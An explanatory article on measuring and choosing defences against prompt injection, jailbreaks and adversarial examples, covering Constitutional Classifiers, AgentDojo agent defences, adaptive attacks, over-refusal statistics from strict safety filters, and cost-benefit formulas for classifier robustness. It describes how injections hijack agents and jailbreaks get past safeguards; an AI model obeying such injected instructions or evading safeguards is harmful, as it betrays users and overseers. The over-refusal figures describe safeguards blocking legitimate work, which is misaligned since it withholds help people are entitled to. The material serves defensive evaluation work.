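Developers can train a language model to resist attacks, as they do with image classifiers, but the model may get worse at other work. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, examines 46 maths problems that the model solved before this training but appeared to fail afterwards. In 20 cases, the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer. In 12, the answer was correct but the marking program rejected it, so the automatic score overstated the decline.

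Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

A second approach leaves the model unchanged and adds classifiers, which are separate models that screen its inputs, its outputs or both. They add computing time and sometimes block legitimate requests. When they screen the documents an agent reads, they may also remove text the agent needs.

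The defences that need the fewest resources change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text as data, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. With either defence, the model may still follow instructions in the untrusted text.

System designs limit what can happen when the model obeys an attacker. Progent uses a language model to work out from the user's request which tool calls the agent may make. CaMeL turns the request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted text, then controls where data from that text may go. These designs can block an injection without recognising it, but they may also block a legitimate step that nobody foresaw.

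### Judging whether an attack succeeded

To grade jailbreaks, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a checklist for each harmful question, based on the answers of a model without safeguards. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's typical answer. The results depend on this threshold. Of 113 jailbreak reports from outside testers, nine contained answers to more than six of ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, but none contained answers to more than five with full detail. Some replies scored well mainly because they were long.

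A successful jailbreak may give an attacker no new abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and had it find software vulnerabilities. Several less capable models could find the same ones. The industry has no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and discover.

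### Measuring protection and cost

An attack success rate per attempt suits an attacker who has one chance, such as someone who sends a single email. For a persistent attacker, testers should report the share of targets that fall within a fixed effort, such as 15 attempts or 100 hours. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

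With p = 1%, this is 14% after 15 attempts and 87% after 200.

Testers can't rely on this formula because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The formula predicts near-certain success by the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%, presumably because some targets are much harder to attack than others. With safeguards, it was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, so the rate also depends on what the agent is doing.

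The benign refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguarded model wrongly declines:

benign refusal rate = legitimate requests declined / all legitimate requests

Companies often report the share of all traffic that a safeguard blocks, because sorting real requests into legitimate and harmful ones takes work. That share includes correct refusals, and it varies with the users, since a chemistry student will trigger a chemical-weapons filter more often than a novelist.

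Developers can usually lower the attack success rate by accepting more refusals, so a fair comparison holds one of the two constant. Anthropic's researchers, for example, often set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks get through.

For agents, testers also measure how many user tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so the attack success rate and the completion rate under attack can add up to more than 100%. Testers should report how much delay and computation the defence adds, preferably on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

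### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, especially attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for the classifiers. In the 2025 version, one classifier checks the user's prompt and another rescores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so the second can stop a reply midway.

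The best-known results for this defence come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got the prototype to answer all ten target questions in at least half as much detail as the unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which is too many for a usable product.

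Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper system with a new constitution covering only chemical weapons. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human attacks did not target this system, so they are not evidence of its robustness. Applying the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons gave a refusal rate of about 1.74%.

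*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half as much detail as the unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
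| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together helps because a reply can look harmless until someone sees the request. Using two stages saves money because the stronger classifier checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. A false alarm in the first stage uses extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. In the last system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's own internal calculations, which needs almost no extra computation. It sends about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries to the stronger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to block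 the exchange. The system refuses 50 of every 100,000 queries.

The reduction in overhead is the most certain of these improvements. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the last system, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about 32% from the 0.073% in the first row of the table. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

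The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found few flaws. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 flaws found across both would be in the last system. The systems also protected different models, and the target questions and payments changed between rounds.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found none in the two-stage system in the third row either, but experts outside the bounty programme found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" therefore depends on who did the testing and which tools they had.

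### When a filter is deliberately too strict

A defence with a low average refusal rate can still refuse some users often. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and they initially blocked almost all biology questions. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own products, a less capable model answers instead. This is less of a problem for the user than a refusal, so testers should count fallbacks and refusals separately.

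More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback to a weaker model, according to an early Anthropic figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The safeguards had a much larger effect on scientific work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On the agent test Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the system passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to the weaker model. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

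A developer can reduce wrongful blocking by improving the classifier or by making it less strict, but only a better classifier improves both safety and usefulness. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the new version kept. By contrast, a cybersecurity update in June introduced a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, though in over 99% of cases it blocked the technique that Amazon had reported.

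### Defences for agents on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test for prompt injection. It simulates services such as a bank, a workplace messaging system and an email account, with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 goals for the attacker. A typical user task is to count the day's appointments, and a typical attacker's goal is to have a security code emailed to a stranger. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because versions of the test differ in size. *SecOPD* used 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, whereas some other papers used 629.

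Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, ran six defences on the 629-case version, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Injection classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
| Spotlighting | 49.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% |
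| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Kairos, their own defence, runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. The operator lists the sources to trust, and Kairos allows an action if its details, such as the account number for a payment, come from one of them. Otherwise it usually holds the action while the agent carries on with a temporary copy of the files. A second language model then approves or refuses the held action after comparing it with the user's request.

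Refusing every held action left the attack success rate about the same but halved the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 85.1% to 42.7%. The second model therefore restored the lost usefulness without measurably weakening security. Kairos also completed more tasks under attack than the undefended agent, which often abandoned the user's task once it followed an injection. When Kairos refuses an action, it tells the agent to continue with the rest of the request.

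Kairos used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack. CaMeL uses about 2.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Kairos's checks also add about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each network request, not counting the time the second model takes to decide.

Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that fail. Kairos scores 0.851 × 0.973, or 82.8%. CaMeL scores 37.9%, below the 43.8% for no defence, although it stopped nearly every attack. An operator whose agent can move large sums of money might still prefer CaMeL, so the two measures are more useful when reported separately.

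These results probably favour Kairos somewhat. Its developers ran the tests, and nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which puts strict defences such as CaMeL at a disadvantage. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so Kairos saw each action labelled with the tool's name and details. In real use it would see only file operations and network requests, which are less informative. The developers also ran each configuration only once, on 97 tasks, so the 2.4-point gap between Kairos and no defence in ordinary use could easily be due to chance.

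### Why fixed prompt sets do not rank defences

The attack in that comparison used the same wording against every defence. Nasr and colleagues found that 12 published defences did far worse against adaptive attackers than their developers had reported. Adaptive attacks can also change how the defences rank.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revises its injections over six rounds, with success or failure as its only feedback. The table shows attack success rates for four of the defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

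| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT (system design) | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (classifier) | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard has a perfect score against the fixed attack, the best of the four defences, but ranks third against the adaptive one. It also prevents the agent from completing a quarter to a half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. DRIFT held up better against the adaptive attack but lowered task completion by 18 points. Even the figures for the adaptive attack may be too low, because the attacker knew nothing about the defence and had only six rounds.

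Kairos also loses its advantage over Progent under this attack. Injections succeeded against Kairos in 8.8% of cases and against Progent in 7.7%, a difference of about four cases out of 389.

Changing the user tasks can also change how the defences rank. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to work out the steps as it goes. Without an attack, an agent with Progent completed only 6.7% of them, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent and 51.7% for one with Kairos. On AgentDojo, Progent had lowered task completion by less than 5 points. Ma and colleagues found that, without a defence, both the adaptive and the fixed attack succeed more often when the user leaves more to the agent, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list instead of specifying a single action. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when requests left the choice of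 action open and 43.3% of the time when they were fully specified.

A low attack success rate may be due more to the model than to the defence. Without any defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so every defence added to that model looked excellent. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for attacks that had up to 15 tries. Success rates across models ranged from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. An operator should test the undefended model first, since switching models may help more than adding a defence.

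A model that scores zero in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

Measured robustness also depends on the attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, language models attacked other models in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the rates were 60% and 7%. Combining three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a comparison that uses a single attacker may favour whichever defence that attacker handles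 badly.

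## Choosing among the tested defences

Once a team has tested its candidate defences with the procedure described earlier, it can put the results in one table. The undefended model gets a row too, because keeping it is one of the options. The invented results below are for an online marketplace that uses an image classifier to find banned goods in sellers' photographs.

| Candidate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy | Delay |
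|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 91% | 0% | 5 ms |
| A | 90% | 72% | 62% | 5 ms |
| B | 93% | 84% | 68% | 20 ms |
| C | 94% | 88% | 50% | 5 ms |
| D | 92% | 85% | 45% | 1,100 ms |
| E | 93% | 86% | 48% | 8 ms |

The team first discards every candidate that misses a hard limit. Suppose the marketplace needs an answer within 100 milliseconds, a clean accuracy of at least 90%, and at least 80% on the worst class. D is too slow, and A's worst-class accuracy is too low, although its robust accuracy is the second highest. The team should set these limits before it sees the results, or it may change them to suit a favourite. A candidate close to a limit needs more testing. If B's worst-class accuracy of 84% comes from 100 photographs, the margin of error is about ±7 points, so the true figure could be below 80%.

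The next step is to discard dominated candidates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. C beats E in all four columns, so E can be discarded. None of the remaining candidates (the undefended model, B and C) dominates another. They form the trade-off front, or Pareto front, where switching to a candidate that is better in one column means accepting a worse result in another.

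Both steps depend on the quality of the tests. E trails C by only one or two points, and with 1,000 images the team can't rule out chance unless it compares the two image by image. A candidate can also reach the front by mistake if it was tested with a weaker attack than the others.

### Thirty-seven malware detectors

In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison among 37 versions of a detector that checks programs in up to three stages. The first stage looks for known malicious patterns and known safe files. In the second, a model examines the file without running it and estimates the probability that it is malware. The third runs the program in an emulator, which takes about 8 seconds, and a second model examines what the program did.

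The versions differ mainly in how many programs reach the emulator. The standard version sends almost every harmless program there, so a check takes at least 4 seconds on average. The other 36 also clear some programs before emulation. Ponte and colleagues created them by combining 12 cut-offs, from 0.01% to 3.7%, with three ways of choosing the training data. At the 3.7% cut-off, the detector clears any program whose malware probability is 3.7% or less, blocks any at 96.3% or more, and emulates the rest. The researchers set every version to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless programs, which makes the detection rates comparable.

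Robustness was measured by adding content to 700 malicious programs without changing what the programs do. The four simulated attackers ranged from one who knew nothing about the detector to one who had copied both the list of malicious patterns and the second-stage model. A program counted as missed if any of its altered versions got through the whole detector.

The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, but about ten times slower than most of the others. The quickest version to train still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, but was much less robust. Ponte and colleagues therefore gave four recommendations, depending on the operator's resources.

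| Operator's situation | Recommended version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No single constraint dominates | Cut-off of 0.3%, both models trained on filtered data | Best at nothing |
| Little computing power for training or use | Cut-off of 3.7%, both models trained on filtered data | An attacker who fools the second stage usually gets through |
| Plenty of computing power for training, little for use | Cut-off of 0.3%, both models trained on all the data | Over 100 hours of preparation and training |
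| Accuracy and robustness matter most | Standard version | At least 4 seconds per program |

The version in the first row comes closest to being the best overall. Under attack, its detection rate was on average less than 10% below the standard version's. Choosing it still means preferring moderate results on every measure to excellent results on one.

The robustness figures are upper bounds, because the attacks targeted only the first two stages or a substitute model, never the emulator stage or the detector as a whole. A stronger attack could harm some versions more than others and change the ranking, although Ponte and colleagues argue that it would only reinforce their comparison. They appear to have set the false-alarm rates on the same test programs they used to compare the versions, so the best of the 37 may look slightly better than it is. An operator should retest the chosen version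 on new programs.

In their tests, even failed attacks slowed the detector, because altered programs were larger and more of them reached the emulator. The table could therefore include a column for delay under attack, which a team with a strict limit on delay should measure as well.

### Expected loss and the break-even attack rate

To choose among the candidates on the front, a team has to decide how much clean accuracy the extra robustness is worth. Bunzel likens a small loss of clean accuracy to an insurance premium. The operator pays it on every ordinary input and benefits only when someone attacks. The expected loss per input is

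(1 − q) × c × (1 − A) + q × k × c × (1 − R) + running cost

where q is the share of inputs attacked, c is the cost of an ordinary error, and k is how many times as much a successful attack costs. A is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. The first term covers mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the second covers successful attacks.

The leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, compared with 96% and 0% for an undefended model. The 96% is only illustrative, because it comes from a smaller network with a different training history. This comparison assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error (k = 1) and that running costs are equal. If attackers alter 1% of inputs, the undefended model makes 496 errors per 10,000 inputs and the defended model makes 658. If they alter 5%, the undefended model makes 880 and the defended model makes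 732.

The break-even attack rate is the share of attacked inputs at which the two losses are equal. Ignoring running costs, it is

q* = ΔA / (ΔA + k × ΔR)

where ΔA is the clean accuracy lost to the defence and ΔR is the robust accuracy gained. With k = 1, this is 2.4 / (2.4 + 75.3), or about 3.1%. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even rate drops to 0.03%, or about one input in 3,100.

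Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues derived the formula for k = 1 in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021). They calculated a break-even attack rate of about 17% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had lost 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy. Better defences have since made protection worthwhile at much lower attack rates.

The break-even rate is sensitive to the baseline. If the operator could instead run the best published CIFAR-10 classifier, with 99.5% clean accuracy, the defence would lower clean accuracy by 5.9 points and the break-even rate would rise from 3.1% to 7.3%. An error in the robust accuracy matters less in this example. If a better attack reduced robust accuracy from 75.3% to 65%, the break-even rate would rise only from 3.1% to 3.6%.

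Running costs also raise the break-even rate. If an ordinary error costs 10 cents and the defence adds a tenth of a cent per input, the rate rises from 3.1% to 4.4%. One-off costs such as training can be divided by the number of inputs the model is likely to process before it is replaced.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) consider how much accuracy an operator can give up before a defence stops being worthwhile. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. They calculate that a defended model needs at least 94.05% accuracy to be worth building, assuming it does as well under attack as on ordinary inputs. If it were only 75.3% accurate under attack, it would need about 94.2% accuracy on ordinary inputs.

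With more than two candidates, the best choice can change several times as the attack rate rises. For the marketplace, with k = 1, the undefended model has the lowest loss up to an attack rate of 3.8%, C between 3.8% and 5.3%, and B above that. A candidate can also be on the front and never have the lowest loss. If C's robust accuracy were 40% instead of 50%, it would still be on the front, but either B or the undefended model would have a lower loss at every attack rate. Samsinger and colleagues found this in published results for one training method. Of the four versions they compared, one was best at attack rates between about 10% and 30%, another was best above 30%, and the other two never were.

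### When the attack rate is unknown

Few operators know what share of their inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of the model's answers, which gives a probable upper limit on the rate. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs contain no attacks, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which rules out the 3.1% break-even rate for k = 1. Ruling out the break-even rate for k = 100 would take about 9,400 inputs without an attack. The method works only if the checkers can recognise an attack, because comparing the model's answers with the correct labels reveals its errors but not which of them an attacker caused.

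The attack rate may also change once a defence is in place. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, an attack is worth trying if its chance of success is greater than

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (gain from success + penalty for failure)

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker $1, success brings $50 and failure carries no penalty. He needs a success rate above 2% to profit, so a defence that lets through 24.7% of attacks won't deter him. If each attempt costs $15, he needs a rate above 30%. He would then stop attacking the defended model but continue to attack an undefended one, so the defence would be worth more than the expected-loss formula gives.

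Samsinger and colleagues expect attacks to be cheap and rarely punished, so attackers will usually make as many as they can. They therefore advise planning for the largest share of inputs that attackers could control, which they think may be as low as 1%. At 1%, the defence in the CIFAR-10 example would clearly be worthwhile with k = 100 but not with k = 1.

An operator who can give only a range for the attack rate can calculate the loss at both ends. The table gives these losses for the CIFAR-10 models per 10,000 inputs, with k = 100 and an ordinary error counted as 1.

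| Model | 1 input in 10,000 attacked | 1 input in 100 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 500 | 10,396 |
| Defended | 665 | 3,104 |

A cautious operator would choose the defended model, because its worst result is the least bad. If attacks turn out to be rare, the defence costs an extra 165, while going without it could cost an extra 7,292. This method depends heavily on the highest number of attacks assumed, because almost any defence looks worthwhile if that number is large enough. The operator should be able to justify it, for example from audits or from the number of accounts that outsiders control.

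### Attackers who choose their inputs

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, but an attacker can pick the images that are easiest to alter. Suppose a seller of banned goods has five photographs of the same item, and an attack on each has an independent 24.7% chance of working. The chance that at least one gets through is 76%. A seller with a copy of the model could test the attacks in private and upload only a photograph that works. The defence would then lengthen the seller's search but stop few of the uploaded photographs.

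For such attackers, the operator should count campaigns instead of inputs and measure the share that succeed within a fixed effort, as in tests of language models. The loss from attacks is the expected number of campaigns multiplied by that share and by the loss from each success. The operator can also set a hard limit, such as no more than one campaign in ten succeeding within 1,000 queries.

Attackers who know little about the model may succeed much less often than the tests suggest. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. If attacks on the undefended model succeed only 33% of the time, even a defence that stopped them all but lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points would have a break-even rate of 6.8% with k = 1. An operator can test against attackers with full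 and with limited knowledge, and use the results as the two ends of a range. The full-knowledge result deserves more weight if outsiders can obtain the model or a close copy.

### What a single score hides

Expected loss adds up harms that fall on different people. When the marketplace wrongly blocks a photograph, an honest seller loses a sale. When an attack succeeds, a buyer may receive something dangerous. The value of k determines how many blocked sellers count as much as one such buyer, and a team can easily treat that choice as merely technical. A low total can also hide very poor results for one class, as with the earlier defence that lost most of its accuracy on stop signs.

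Hard limits deal with part of this problem, because no saving elsewhere can make up for missing one. For the rest, the team can work out how large k would have to be for the defence to pay:

k* = (1 − q) × ΔA / (q × ΔR)

For the CIFAR-10 models, k* is about 32 if one input in 1,000 is attacked, so the choice depends on whether a successful attack is at least 32 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Managers and the people affected can discuss this comparison without knowing how the model works.

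### Combining defences

If no single defence is good enough, a team might combine two. Suppose each fails against 25% of attacks. If the failures were independent, about 6% would get past both. If both fail against the same attacks, 25% still get through and the second defence only adds overhead.

Related defences often fail on the same inputs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ImageNet pictures to get past one simple diffusion purifier, then sent the same pictures through eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and several diffusion methods. The attack had a perturbation budget of 4/255 and used no information about the eight targets.

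The altered pictures fooled the classifier between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time, depending on the purifier. The average was 79.5% across the eight purifiers, or 80.4% with a test that used no purifier included. An attack prepared on the classifier without any purifier succeeded at most 32.8% of the time against the same eight. Keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between several at random, may therefore add little protection.

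The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for some systems, because every purifier was paired with the same classifier and the attacker had full access to it. But that does not explain the whole effect. With the same classifier, the attack Wang and colleagues prepared on the diffusion purifier succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time, while the one they prepared on a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time.

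Adversarially trained classifiers shared fewer weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested four with different architectures, and an attack prepared on one fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. For each pair, the transferred attack succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as an attack made directly on the target. They did not test whether attacks transfer between different kinds of defence, such as from a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier, so these results don't show that mixing kinds solves the problem of shared weaknesses.

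A layer's value can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In the standard version of the malware detector, the list of known patterns stopped about 75% of attacks by people who hadn't seen it, but only about 25% of attacks by people who knew the list and avoided its patterns. In the version with the 3.7% cut-off, the emulator stage stopped almost no attacks that had passed the first two stages, because its model had trained on only 3,373 programs instead of 67,611.

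A team should therefore treat a combination of defences as a new candidate, with its own row in the table, and attack it as a whole. The team should also measure the combination's clean accuracy, because two filters that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate inputs may together block up to 2%. A layer that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as a limit on payments, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

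### Keeping the undefended model and restricting its use

Sometimes the best choice is to keep the undefended model and restrict its use with the ordinary security measures described earlier. Some of these measures lower q by making attacks rarer, and others lower k by limiting the harm from each attack. Both kinds make defending the model itself less worthwhile.

Suppose the two CIFAR-10 models were deciding which payments to approve, with one payment in 1,000 attacked and k = 100. A cap on automatic payments might reduce k to 10. The table gives the loss per 10,000 payments, again counting an ordinary error as 1.

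| Model | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1,400 | 500 |
| Defended | 886 | 664 |

The defended model is better without the cap, but the undefended model with the cap has the lowest loss of all, provided that handling the larger payments by hand costs less than the difference in loss.

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should start with such measures. In one of their cases, a tax office in China used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals fooled the system with stolen photographs and faked video, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key, instead of relying on a more robust face recogniser.

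Raff and colleagues also describe a case in which changes outside the model were not enough. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made its model treat a file as safe. Adding this text to malware got it past the program. Because access controls can't protect a product sold to the public, Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. They also advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to others to take robustness seriously.

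They based their general advice partly on how few real attacks they could find in 2023. They expected such attacks to become more common as companies closed easier routes, and automated attacks have since improved, so an operator should recheck the attack rate periodically.

If every candidate, including the undefended model with restrictions, fails to meet at least one hard limit, the operator should not use the model for that purpose. Relaxing a limit at that stage would defeat the point of setting it.

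### Records and retesting

The team should record its decision in enough detail that anyone reviewing it later can see why it was made. The record should include the threat model, the hard limits and the date the team set them, the full results table, and the result for each test input. It should also list the exact versions of the model, data and attack code, the hardware used to measure delay, and the estimates of q, k and c, with their ranges and the names of the people who chose them. Any restriction on use should be recorded too, because someone who later removes a payment cap may not realise that the decision to go without a defence depended on it.

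A measurement of robustness can become outdated although the model has not changed. The operator should test again when:

- someone retrains the model or changes its preprocessing, thresholds or surrounding filters;
- researchers publish a successful attack on the defence, or on a related one that may share its weaknesses;
- the ordinary inputs change, as they do quickly with malware;
- audits suggest that the attack rate has crossed the break-even rate;
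- the model takes on a new task, or its mistakes become more expensive.

A regular date for retesting is also useful, because an operator may not hear about a new attack. If the model changes every month, a full adaptive test may be too expensive to repeat for every update. The operator can then run a standard attack on each update and save the expert-run adaptive test for larger changes.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

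The European Union's AI Act will make testing and record-keeping legal duties for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Security measures must suit the risks and circumstances and, "where appropriate", address adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

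The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and names no particular attack or defence, so a provider has to justify its own choice. A results table with stated limits is a reasonable way to do so. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, covers whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and recorded its robustness tests. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and aim to inform the standards and measurement methods meant to fill in the details.

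The EU postponed the rules partly because of delays in preparing those standards, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.
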